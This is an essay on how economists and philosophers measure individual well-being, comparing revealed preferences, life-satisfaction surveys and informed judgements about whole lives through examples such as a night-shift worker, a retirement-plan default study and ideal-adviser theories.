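# Revealed Preferences, Satisfaction and Informed Life Projects as Measures of Individual Well-Being

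## Choices, satisfaction and informed judgement as evidence of well-being

Well-being is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers usually define it as what is non-instrumentally good for someone, meaning good for them in itself, apart from what it leads to (*Well-Being*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This differs from moral value, since giving money to charity may be the right thing to do whether or not it does the giver any good. Philosophers argue about what well-being consists in. Economists and governments have a more practical problem because they cannot observe well-being and have to infer it from something they can. For a long time they relied mostly on what people choose, but more recently many have turned to surveys of how satisfied people are. Some welfare economists think both are poor substitutes for a person's informed judgement about what makes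 a life good.

Choices, satisfaction and informed judgement can provide conflicting evidence about one person's well-being. Imagine Marta, who packs orders in a warehouse at night. She has twice turned down the day shift, which pays 10% less, and she rates her satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10. But she knows that working nights harms her sleep, she rarely sees her friends, and when she thinks it through, she concludes that she would be better off on days, even with the lower pay. She stays because she dreads the change, and she gives an 8 because most of the people she compares herself with have no steady job. An official who relied on her choices and her satisfaction score would see no reason to move her to the day shift, because only her considered judgement suggests that she would be better off there.

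### Lives, rankings and scores

In economics, a preference is a comparison between options, such as Marta preferring day shifts to night shifts. An ordering combines such comparisons into a ranking from best to worst, with ties allowed. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that options ranked higher get higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, not the gaps between them, so if Marta ranks day shifts above night shifts and night shifts above unemployment, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking just as well as 900, 2 and 1.

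The levels of a utility function reflect only how a person ranks the options, so two people's utility functions cannot show which of them is better off. That would take an interpersonal comparison of well-being, which requires more than two separate rankings. Economists traditionally regarded such comparisons as value judgements with no empirical basis, a view they associate with Lionel Robbins.

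In *Inequality, income, and well-being*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013) describe a person by three separate elements, (ℓ, R, S).

The list ℓ holds the life dimensions, which are the aspects of a life that may matter to the person, such as income, health, leisure and the nature of their work. It can also include feelings. Marta's ℓ might be €2,000 a month, bad sleep, few friends and a secure job. The life she turned down, ℓ′, might be €1,800 a month, normal sleep, more friends and the same job security.

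R is Marta's life project, which the chapter defines as "an informed judgment about what makes a life good or bad". It is an ordering of possible lists. The expression ℓ′ R ℓ means that she considers the life ℓ′ at least as good as the life ℓ, while P denotes strict preference and I denotes indifference. Marta strictly prefers ℓ′ to ℓ, so ℓ′ P ℓ. R covers lives she has never been offered as well as those she has had the chance to choose.

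S is her satisfaction score, here S(ℓ) = 8. She arrives at it by comparing her life with some standard, and another person with the same life and the same life project might use a different standard and answer 5. So although the score is a number, it may not be more informative than a ranking.

Decancq and colleagues deliberately leave choices out of this description, because research on decision-making has found many cases in which people's behaviour departs from their own well-informed preferences. Marta's behaviour is at best a clue to R. They also assume that (ℓ, R, S) contains everything needed to judge how well off someone is, so her intelligence, for example, counts only to the extent that it affects one of the three. This is a strong assumption, since anyone who thinks the other lives open to her matter has to find a way to include them in ℓ.

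A measure of well-being is then a rule, WB(ℓ, R, S), that assigns each description a level of well-being comparable across people. Much of the disagreement among welfare economists is about which of the three elements the rule should use.

### Three families of theory

Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three families. According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern advocate, measured both by intensity and duration. The view is natural because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a flawless illusion of, for example, writing a great novel. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel and not merely feel as if they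 had. Hedonists reply that we get more pleasure from activities when we value them for their own sake, so hedonism can explain this reluctance.

According to preference theories, which philosophers often call desire theories, a life is good to the extent that the person gets what they want. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that in the standard version the desired thing only has to happen, and the person need not feel fulfilled. This answers the experience machine objection, because the deluded novelist has not written a novel. Ill-informed desires are a harder problem. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Many theorists respond by counting only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts. To judge a whole life, one can either add up all its fulfilled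 and frustrated desires or ask which life the person most wants to lead overall. The results can differ, since someone may prefer a life in which fewer of their desires come true. R is closer to the second method.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics find this élitist. Defenders can include autonomy on the list and reply that holding a view about what is good for people does not entitle anyone to impose it on them.

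The indicators correspond only loosely to the families of theories. A satisfaction question is not a very good measure for hedonists, although it looks like one, because people answer it by judging their lives. Psychologists distinguish these judgements from the pleasant and unpleasant feelings that hedonists care about. Daniel Kahneman, who wants to measure those feelings, prefers methods that record them through the day.

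### Constituting well-being and indicating it

Someone who says that economists should look at preferences may mean that satisfying a person's preferences constitutes well-being. They may instead mean that preferences are evidence of well-being, just as a high temperature is evidence of an infection.

During the twentieth century, economists moved from treating preferences as evidence of well-being to treating their satisfaction as well-being itself. In Heathwood's account, A. C. Pigou still believed in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, which he measured indirectly through people's desires, expressed in money. Later economists stopped defining welfare in terms of consciousness. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual is that individual's own wants and preferences. Convenience played a part in this change, because purchases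 are easier to observe than pleasure.

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare is not the same thing as preference satisfaction. People often want things for the sake of others, and even when they are looking after themselves, a false belief can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson still regard preferences as reliable indicators of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that welfare is not the satisfaction of informed and rational preferences either. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that welfare can still be said to consist in preference satisfaction if the preferences are based on accurate information and considered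 judgement, without requiring complete knowledge.

The evidential claim is attractive for policy because a government can use it without first settling what well-being is, which philosophers still dispute. Its usefulness depends on how often people's choices meet the conditions set out in Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* For a choice to be evidence of what is good for the chooser, the person must have true beliefs about the alternatives, be competent at evaluating what is good for them, and be aiming at their own good. A smoker who knows the risks but lacks the will to quit fails the last condition, as does someone who gives their sandwich to a starving stranger. To tell when the conditions hold without a theory of well-being, Hausman appeals to platitudes that nearly everyone accepts, such as that illness makes people worse off.

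Hersch objects that the same platitudes also support other indicators. People are often competent judges of how their lives are going, so satisfaction surveys are evidence of well-being too. Survey answers are fallible evidence, as choices are. In one experiment, finding a dime on a copying machine greatly raised people's reported happiness with their lives as a whole. When choices and survey answers both pass the test but disagree, the evidential account offers no way to decide between them.

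This seems right, though the account handles Marta's case better than one might expect from Hersch's argument. She refused the day shift out of dread, which is a reason to discount her refusals as evidence of what is good for her. The problem is how an official would know to discount them. The best reason to think her choices are misleading is her own considered view that the other life is better, and an official who relies on that view is already treating R as the standard for checking the rest.

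### Subjective welfarism and Sen's two charges

The simplest rule is to use the satisfaction score as the measure of well-being: WB(ℓ, R, S) = S(ℓ). This is the survey-based form of subjective welfarism, the view that social states should be judged only by people's levels of subjective satisfaction or happiness. (The word "subjective" is needed because some economists use "welfarism" for any approach that starts from personal well-being.) The view had lost support among welfare economists by the 1980s, but it revived when survey research seemed to show that satisfaction could be measured after all. Kahneman and Richard Layard, among others, concluded that policy could return to something like Bentham's programme. Layard defends the view by arguing that anyone who overrides people's own reports is playing God. *What good is happiness?* (Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, 2008) objects that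 making a quantity easier to measure does not make it the right one to pursue.

The damaging objections to subjective welfarism came largely from the economist Amartya Sen, who raised two in 1985. He called one of them physical-condition neglect. Satisfaction and happiness are mental attitudes, and they may not reflect a person's actual condition. A hungry, sick and homeless person may adapt and score well, having "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies". In the notation, S can stay level while ℓ gets much worse. Conversely, someone with expensive tastes may be dissatisfied despite having plenty.

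The other charge, valuation neglect, is that a measure built on happiness or desire leaves out the person's own assessment of what is worth having, which is what R records. Valuing a life means reflecting on it and reaching a judgement, while being happy or desiring something need not involve any reflection. The charge has most force against measures of feeling. Answering a satisfaction question does require a judgement, so defenders of satisfaction measures can say that S is a summary of R. But S is not only a summary of R, because the score also depends on the standard the person happens to use.

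### Functionings and capabilities

Sen did not want to go back to counting income, because people differ in what they can do with it. A bicycle gives little mobility where there are no safe roads, and the same meal nourishes two people differently if one does heavy labour. He proposed to look at functionings instead. These are entries in ℓ that describe what a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished, being able to get about, and appearing in public without shame.

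Achieved functionings leave out the options a person had. In Sen's best-known example, one person is undernourished because she is destitute, while another is wealthy but fasts for religious reasons. Their nourishment is identical, but hardly anyone would call them equally badly off, because the one who fasts could eat. Sen therefore added capabilities, the sets of functionings that a person is really able to choose from.

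Capabilities have proved hard to measure. Counting the options in a set ignores how good they are, and valuing a set by its best option ignores the freedom that capabilities were meant to capture. Decancq and colleagues describe another problem, which Fleurbaey had raised earlier. Suppose Bob has every option that Ann has and some more, but chooses badly, and Ann ends up with the better life. A measure based only on the sets has to rank Bob at least as high as Ann. One remedy, which Sen had suggested, is to include the choice in the description of the functioning, so that "going without food when food was available" is a different entry in ℓ from "going without food". This also allows the three-part description to take account of the lives open to a person, but it requires finding out how people came to live as they do.

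Researchers must still decide which functionings to include and how to weigh them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a universal list, while Sen would leave the list to public debate. In practice, researchers' lists are much alike, and nearly all include material consumption, health, work, social relations and the environment. Weights are more contentious because almost any fixed set will conflict with somebody's own view of what matters in life, which invites the charge of paternalism. Fleurbaey and colleagues reject the conclusion of many economists that the only alternatives are paternalism and subjective welfarism. They argue that one can weigh the entries in each person's ℓ by that person's own R and disregard the level of S.

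### Who counts as worst off

Egalitarian policy depends on which of these measures is used. If a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, then the direction of the transfer depends on who counts as better off under the chosen measure.

Decancq and colleagues describe two people in the same job. One grew up poor, had little schooling and is glad to have found work. The other has rich parents and a university degree, and is dissatisfied because he is convinced he was entitled to something better. If satisfaction is the measure of well-being, the graduate is worse off, and moving income to him from his contented colleague counts as progress, which many people will find hard to accept.

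The stakes are larger in comparisons between countries. Using figures from the *Human Development Report* of 2007/2008, Fleurbaey and colleagues compare an average Icelander with a university degree, an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years with an average inhabitant of Sierra Leone who has no schooling, an income of $806 and a life expectancy of 41.8 years. If both have grown used to their circumstances and report the same satisfaction, a measure based on S would show no inequality between them, although both would very probably prefer the Icelander's life. The equal scores are hypothetical, but the example shows that people can report the same satisfaction while agreeing that one of them has the better life.

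The choice of measure can also affect ordinary policy, as two cases discussed by Hersch show. Richard Easterlin found that income and happiness are much more closely related within a country than between countries or over time. If he is right, which other economists dispute, a government that measures well-being by income per head will make growth a central aim, while one that measures it by satisfaction may not. In the second case, Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman asked colonoscopy patients to rate their pain during the procedure and to evaluate the whole procedure afterwards. The later evaluations, which Hersch treats as the patients' preferences, had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.03), but a fairly strong one (0.67) with the average of the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. A hospital that adds up the pain from moment to moment should keep the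 procedure short, but one that goes by what patients prefer afterwards may have reason to prolong it if the extra minutes at the end are mild.

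## What observed choices reveal and what they leave out

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study consumers by looking at prices and purchases, without measuring anything that went on in their heads. If a shopper buys bundle a when she could have afforded bundle b, she reveals a preference for a over b. An economist who sees enough purchases at enough different prices can piece together her ranking of bundles. Samuelson wanted the ranking as a basis for the theory of demand. Welfare economists also use it to judge what makes people better off, which requires much stronger assumptions about what the same data show.

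### The weak axiom

Purchases yield a ranking only if they are consistent with one another. The simplest condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who chooses a when b is affordable must never choose b when a is affordable.

A shopper might buy only bread and cheese. One week both cost €1, and she buys four loaves and two cheeses, written (4, 2), for €6. She could have bought (2, 3) for €5, so she reveals a preference for (4, 2) over (2, 3). The next week bread still costs €1 but cheese costs €3, and she buys (2, 3) for 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = €11. She could have bought (4, 2) for 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = €10, so she now reveals the opposite preference, which violates the axiom. No utility function can represent both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

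The violation does not show whether she made an error or, if she did, what it was. She may have misread a label, had a visitor who likes cheese, or grown fonder of cheese herself. The theory assumes that tastes stay fixed over the period observed, so a change of taste between the two weeks looks just like an error.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a shopper's finite list of purchases satisfies a condition related to the weak axiom, which also rules out longer cycles (a over b, b over c, c over a), then some utility function fits all of them. An economist can then describe the shopper as if she were maximising something, but whether she really is remains open. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, cites a proof that people who choose by running down a checklist also satisfy the weak axiom. Someone who rejects every flat without a lift, then every flat without a balcony,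 and so on until one is left will look consistent, though she may never have asked herself which flat would be best for her.

The test can also be too easy to pass. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income rises, anything she buys with her whole budget after the rise was unaffordable before it, so no purchase could violate the axiom. Marta faced the same two shifts both times and made the same choice, so she passes the test, but we learn almost nothing from this about whether she chose well.

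### From choices to well-being

Hersch's conditions that the chooser has true beliefs and is aiming at her own good belong to a longer argument from choice to well-being. Its premises are roughly these:

1. If a person chooses x when y is available, she prefers x to y.
2. Her preference rests on accurate information about x and y.
3. Her preference concerns her own good.
4. Satisfying a preference of that kind makes her better off.

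If all four hold, her choice is good evidence that x is better for her than y. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo describes a simpler version as the received view in welfare economics. It holds that preferences determine choices and that satisfying any preference makes a person better off, so every choice benefits the chooser. He suspects the only reason to accept this view is that it makes welfare easy to measure.

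Hausman uses Romeo to test the link between choice and preference. Romeo drinks poison when Juliet is alive and about to wake. He could have lived with her, yet nobody would conclude that he preferred death to that life, because he thought she was dead. Choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so an observer who knows only what Romeo did cannot work out what he wanted. If she also knows what he believed, she can conclude that he preferred death to life without Juliet, but she has to learn his belief from something other than the choice.

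Even well-informed people often choose things for reasons that have little to do with their own good. In 1977 Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick and you act to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and your own well-being is involved. If it does not make you worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her, so her choices are a poor guide to her well-being even when she makes no mistake.

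An economist can reply that the committed person must have preferred, all things considered, to do what she did. That is true in one sense of "prefer". Fanciullo takes from Hausman the example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that, given the promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo explains the difference by distinguishing desires for things that attract us from desires that merely move us to act, like the desire to go to the dentist. If preferences include everything that moves Jill, her choices track her preferences, but satisfying them need not benefit her. If they include only what attracts her, satisfying them is more closely tied to her welfare, but she does not always choose accordingly. I think this is the most damaging point against the received view, which needs the first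 sense of "prefer" to infer preferences from choices and the second to infer welfare from preferences.

Sen's 1993 example of the last apple is a problem for the weak axiom itself. A dinner guest politely leaves the only apple in a bowl, but she would have taken one if there had been two. She chooses nothing over an apple from the smaller menu and an apple over nothing from the larger one, which violates the axiom. Economists call this menu dependence, meaning that an option's value to the chooser depends on what else is on offer.

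One could keep the choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there is another" as different options. This is reasonable here, but Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if economists put every feature of a situation into the description of the options, each option will appear in only one decision. No two choices could then conflict, and no choice could be used to predict or judge another.

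### When choosing is part of the good

Even if a person is well informed and thinking only of how she will feel, it does not follow that an official should give her what she would have chosen. Bernheim describes someone who can split a cash prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. She splits it because she would feel guilty keeping it all, but she might be happiest if somebody else gave her the whole prize.

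He builds the case on a model of temptation. Let f(x) be how much she enjoys outcome x, and g(x) how virtuous it is. Her well-being when she picks x from a menu is

f(x) − α × (the highest g on the menu − g(x)),

where α measures how much guilt hurts. To put illustrative numbers on it, let the whole prize have f = 8 and g = 0, the equal split f = 3 and g = 1, and α = 20. If she chooses for herself, the split gives her 3 and the whole prize gives her 8 − 20 = −12, so she splits. If she simply receives the whole prize, she has passed up nothing more virtuous and gets 8. Now swap the two values of f. She still splits the prize, but this time she would be worse off with all of it. Her choices depend on g and her well-being on f, and no record of what she picks would tell the two women apart.

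An obvious remedy is to ask whether she would like someone else to decide. Bernheim replies that she would still be responsible for accepting the offer, so she might refuse it out of guilt too. Such cases don't arise if people care only about outcomes and not about how they come about. Economists usually assume this, which is harmless for choices about bread and cheese but less so for gifts or decisions about a dying parent.

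### What nobody chooses

Much of what makes a life go well or badly, such as a congenital illness, is hardly a matter of choice. Economists can estimate how people trade income against leisure from the hours they work. But someone who is chronically ill cannot buy full health, so her purchases do not reveal how much income she would give up for it, even though her R may clearly rank combinations of income and health. Decancq and colleagues note that surveys can cover such dimensions by asking people about hypothetical trade-offs or their satisfaction.

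Some choices do involve health, but they usually involve other things too. Marta's choice of shift affected more than her sleep, so an economist cannot infer from it what her sleep is worth to her. To separate the value of sleep from the value of everything else, the economist would need to observe many workers choosing among many jobs, and even then the result would be an average over people whose life projects differ.

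### A default in a retirement plan

So far we have been interpreting choices that people actively make. But in many decisions about money, people do nothing and get the default.

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that offered a 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages. Employees originally had to wait a year to join, then sign up by form or telephone. On 1 April 1998 the company dropped the waiting period for everyone and began enrolling new recruits automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a money market fund unless they opted out. Recruits could leave the plan or change their contribution rate or fund at any time.

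Madrian and Shea compared recruits from the year after the change with those from the year before it, who became eligible on the same day but still had to sign up themselves. They looked at both groups when their members had worked there for 3 to 15 months.

| | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Contributing exactly 3% of pay | 4.4% | 65.1% |

The second row is more surprising. Madrian and Shea calculate that 52.9% of the automatic group would have been at 3% if the default had only drawn in people who would otherwise have stayed out. The other 12% or so who were at 3% seem to be people who would have joined anyway at a different rate. Many of them would presumably have chosen a higher rate, since 6% was the most common among people who chose for themselves. So the default probably raised saving for some employees and lowered it for others.

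The data come from one company, which did not assign people to the two schemes at random. The comparison also somewhat overstates the default's effect, because the earlier recruits had had only three months to sign up when Madrian and Shea counted them. But the short window cannot explain most of the gap, since only 49.4% of those recruits had joined a year later, even though the employer was by then adding 50 cents to every dollar they contributed, up to 6% of pay. Their earlier eligibility also made little difference, since 48.7% of an older cohort that had to wait a year to join were in the plan after the same length of service.

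If all of these people were revealing their preferences, most of one group preferred to save and about half of a very similar group preferred not to. Some of those who stayed out may have preferred to avoid the chore of signing up, as a defender of revealed preference could say. But it is hard to believe that half the workforce would, on reflection, give up the employer's money to avoid a phone call. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as the company's advice. Those who took it as advice were responding to what they thought the company knew, so an observer again needs to know their beliefs before she can infer what they want.

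### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel try to keep choice as the standard of welfare while admitting that choices conflict. They separate a person's options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect her choice but that an official should ignore when judging the outcome. Examples are which option is the default and when she decides. They count x as better for her than y only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

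To tell a condition from a feature of an option, they suggest imagining that an official makes a person's decision for her. A red car is still red if the official picks it, so its colour is a feature of the option. But "chosen by her at the last minute" is no longer true if the official chooses, so the timing is an ancillary condition. They accept that economists will draw the line in different places.

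The rule is attractive partly because it gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference when people's choices are consistent. Its rankings also never form a cycle, even when the choices do. Suppose that, when offered pairs, someone picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a when offered all three. The rule ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. Nor does the rule ever rank anything on a menu above an option she picked from it, if that choice is accepted. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the rules with this last property, theirs ranks the most pairs.

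This approach leaves options unranked in many of the cases where one would most like an answer. The bread-and-cheese shopper chose each bundle when she could have had the other, so the bundles are unranked. For Sen's polite guest, taking the apple and taking nothing are also unranked. Bernheim and Rangel give an example, based loosely on an experiment with jam, in which a shopper takes strawberry when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but takes nothing when there are thirty. They think that one can argue for either the jam or nothing, and that her choices alone do not settle it. If the two groups of recruits at Madrian and Shea's company really were alike, more than a third of the staff would have been in the plan under one scheme and out of it under the other, so joining and staying out would be unranked for all of them.

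An analyst can get more answers by leaving out choices that should not count. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, for example when the circumstances confuse or manipulate people, but they want an explicit and preferably objective reason. Fumagalli describes an exception from Bernheim's later work for demonstrable mistakes, where someone's understanding of the options when she chooses conflicts with the information she has. This would cover a misread label, but not Marta's choices, because she knows the facts about both shifts and has refused days each time. The rule is designed to detect conflict between choices, and Marta has made the same mistake consistently, so on her record so far it ranks nights above days.

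### The same choices from different preferences

Quite different preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, as Bernheim explains at length, so it is difficult to resolve the conflicts by working out what people really prefer.

His main illustration is a common pattern of impatience. For example, a woman can have a treat worth 10 to her on Friday or one worth 15 on Saturday. On Thursday she plans to wait for Saturday, but on Friday she gives in and takes the smaller treat. Economists can reproduce this by assuming that she halves the value of anything not happening today. On Thursday she then compares 5 with 7.5, and on Friday she compares 10 with 7.5.

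One interpretation is that she cares about both days equally, and that the pull of an immediate reward leads her to choose badly on Friday. The Saturday treat is then better for her. Another is that she really does value things half as much for each day she has to wait. From Thursday's point of view, the Friday treat is then worth 5 and the Saturday treat 3.75, so the Friday treat is better for her. Her mistake comes on Thursday, when anxiety about the future makes her overrate what is further off. Bernheim lists several more interpretations, including one on which a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer bargain inside her. They all predict the same behaviour, so choice data cannot show which is right, although they lead to different advice.

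Most people will find the first interpretation more natural, and I expect they are right in many cases. But they are relying on something other than her choices, such as what she says the next morning or what they know about their own lapses. Bernheim doubts that brain scans would settle the matter, because a scan may identify several motives at work without showing which of them deserves the name of preference. (Researchers who try to compute people's goals from their behaviour have since proved more general results of this kind.)

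This is why Bernheim and Rangel define welfare directly by choice and leave the two treats unranked. In their view, choices can guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". This position is coherent, but it sets aside the "something else", which is what we want to know about when we ask how well a person's life is going.

### Why choices still count

Choices are still evidence of well-being, and officials have good reasons to think hard before overriding them. Bernheim gives three grounds for deferring to choice. First, choices are often good proxies for well-being, because people generally know more about their own lives than an official does and have to live with the result. Second, deference makes for better government, since officials who can correct people's choices will sometimes misuse that power. Third, choice may deserve respect for its own sake.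 An adult who picks the worse of two jobs may be entitled to have it, whatever that does to her well-being. This third ground concerns what others may do to her, and gives no reason to think the job is good for her.

Choices also have practical advantages over survey answers. A person who tells a survey that she would pay €500 a year for cleaner air does not have to hand over the money, and economists have found that answers to hypothetical questions can differ from what people do when their choices have real consequences. She would also have a reason to exaggerate if she knew that compensation depended on her answer. In addition, a vast number of choices are already on record. Madrian and Shea drew their findings from company records, and employees in a survey probably would not have named the default as the reason for their saving.

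But the same study also shows a limit of the cheap-talk argument, because staying with a default takes about as little effort or sacrifice as talking. The argument is much stronger when a person actively makes a decision that requires her to give something up, preferably more than once and under different conditions.

### Valuing opportunities instead

The economist Robert Sugden agrees that people's choices are often incoherent, and concludes that economists should stop trying to satisfy preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* he writes that the failures of the standard theory are systemic and cannot all be explained as errors in decision-making. He doubts that there is a consistent chooser inside each person whose wishes an economist could recover. He still wants to keep the presumption in favour of letting people buy what they like, so he looks for a defence of it that does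 not need coherent preferences.

Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, bases that defence on the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. An arrangement is better for a person if it keeps all her options and adds another that she might conceivably want. It does not matter whether she would choose the new option, or whether her choices tomorrow will be consistent with today's. Her future tastes will be hers too, even if she would not approve of them now, and it is good for her to be free to act on them.

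Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, replies that the criterion can compare two sets of options only when one contains the other. Most policies add some options and remove others. A tax that pays for a bus service, for example, leaves people with less to spend but more places they can get to, so the criterion cannot be used to judge it. Counting the options instead would require deciding whether two buses five minutes apart are two options or one. That is hard to decide without asking what people care about, and Sugden wants to define opportunity independently of preferences.

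Fumagalli also doubts that more options are always good. Extra options can make decisions harder or expose someone to an addiction. Many people restrict their own future choices, for instance by keeping cigarettes out of the house. Sugden's account gives no value to the opportunity to do so, because he pictures a responsible person as someone who identifies with whatever she will later choose. Sugden regards such self-restraint as exceptional. Fumagalli answers that it is common, and sees no reason to favor the self who acts over the self who plans.

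I think Fumagalli has the stronger argument on self-restraint. He is less fair to Sugden in asking for a measure of welfare, since Sugden is mainly trying to say what people can reasonably want from their institutions. But Sugden's criterion leaves out too much to judge how well someone is doing. Recruits at Madrian and Shea's company were free to join the plan or stay out under either scheme, so both schemes gave them the same opportunity. The criterion therefore treats the schemes as equal, although many recruits will retire with very different amounts of money depending on the scheme.

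## Informed judgement about what makes a life good

A shopper who misreads a label, a smoker who cannot quit and a new employee who keeps putting off joining the retirement plan all make choices they would probably not make if they knew the facts and thought about them calmly. On one view, what is good for them is whatever they would want under those conditions. Philosophers have worked on this idea for well over a century, usually by imagining an improved version of the person and asking what she would prefer. A life project rests on the same idea but requires less improvement, because the person only has to reach an informed judgement, as Marta did when she thought about her shifts and concluded that day shifts would be better.

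### From rational plans to ideal advisers

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach further back, to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. By this test, if someone fully acquainted with both x and y prefers x for itself, leaving morality aside, x does more for her well-being.

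John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives in 1971. He held that a person's good is the plan of life she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and thought carefully about how her life would go under each plan. A plan includes her aims and a view about which aims take priority when they conflict.

Richard Brandt, writing in 1979, was more interested in how information changes desires. In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts as vividly as possible and at the right moment. Brandt considered desires that fade under this treatment irrational. A man who dreads dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the aversion after picturing enough harmless dogs. One worry is that enough repetition could also weaken a sensible desire. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish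 it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this doesn't help, because what "would actually" happen under a treatment nobody has undergone is still hypothetical.

Harsanyi made people's own wants the ultimate criterion of their good, but he meant their "true" preferences, which can differ from the ones they show. These are the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He also wanted to exclude preferences arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This exclusion makes sense in a theory of which preferences society should serve, but not in a measure of how someone's life is going, since satisfying a spiteful wish may well do the spiteful person some good.

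In 1986, James Griffin also tied well-being to informed desire, though he thought it reasonable to desire things because they are valuable. If he is right, we have to know what is valuable before we can tell which desires are reasonable. Most philosophers in this tradition hoped to avoid that question by explaining value in terms of desire.

All of these versions have trouble with the fact that a better-informed person may need different things. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to spend the evening on a hard problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer. Peter Railton's formula of 1986 was meant for such cases. A person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of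 him, contemplating his actual situation, "would want himself to want". If Marta⁺ is Marta with full information and no errors of reasoning, the formula becomes:

x is good for Marta if and only if Marta⁺, thinking about Marta's situation, would want Marta to want x.

Marta⁺ has no use for a conversation with someone who works days, because she already knows what it is like, but she might well want Marta to have one. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a later proposal, idealises the wishes of humanity in a similar way.)

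### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Fumagalli sorts preferences by how much improvement they require. Actual preferences are the ones a person has when she chooses. Informed preferences are those she can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Both informed and ideal preferences must also be consistent (for example, she can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), though informed preferences can have some gaps and inconsistencies.

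When the manager offers Marta the day shift, her actual preference is to stay on her current shift, but her informed preference is to take the offer. Nobody, including Marta, knows her ideal preference. Marta⁺ might want her to leave the warehouse and train as a nurse.

R consists of informed preferences over whole lives. A list of Marta's wants would include more pay, more sleep and more evenings with friends, but nobody could work out from it whether she should accept 10% less pay to get the other two. The value of each item also depends on the rest. For example, free evenings are worth less to her if her friends have moved away. A list also gives too much weight to recurring wants. Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day satisfies twenty cravings, yet she may prefer a life with neither the cravings nor the cigarettes.

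In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) argues that life satisfaction theories are the same as what he calls the global desire theory, the view that well-being depends on such overall preferences. He also argues that this is the only view on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well. Even if he is right, a person's overall judgement can differ from the number she gives in a survey.

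A person's ranking of lives can depend on which life she is leading. Someone who moves to the country may come to prefer it to the city, although she would still have preferred the city if she had stayed. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it while leading a different one. It also rejects the idea that your preferences between two lives settle which is better for you. Rankings that change in this way are a serious difficulty if R is what makes one life better than another. If R is only evidence, one can check whether the ranking would stay the same after the move. Marta's probably would, since she already prefers days and is unlikely to miss the tiredness, but the woman choosing between city and country has no stable ranking to consult.

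### Can one person know what every life is like?

The best-known attack on full information comes from Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. To judge how good certain lives would be for her, an adviser must know what they are like from the inside.
2. She can know this only by living them, or by something very similar.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another as an ordinary person living it would.

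So no single adviser can compare all the lives open to someone. Suppose the adviser tries them one after another. After making a fortune as a trader, she cannot experience a convent as a woman who never left her village would. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering the convent alongside a trader's memories is different from having been content there, and Sobel suspects that recovering so many lives might drive her mad. She might also conclude that the less informed person she is advising would be better off dead, as we might think of ourselves after a severe brain injury.

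Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 article. Norlin's (1995) review explains that choosing a life of sympathy over one of resolute obtuseness, unlike choosing licorice ice cream over peach, means developing some sensibilities and stifling others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

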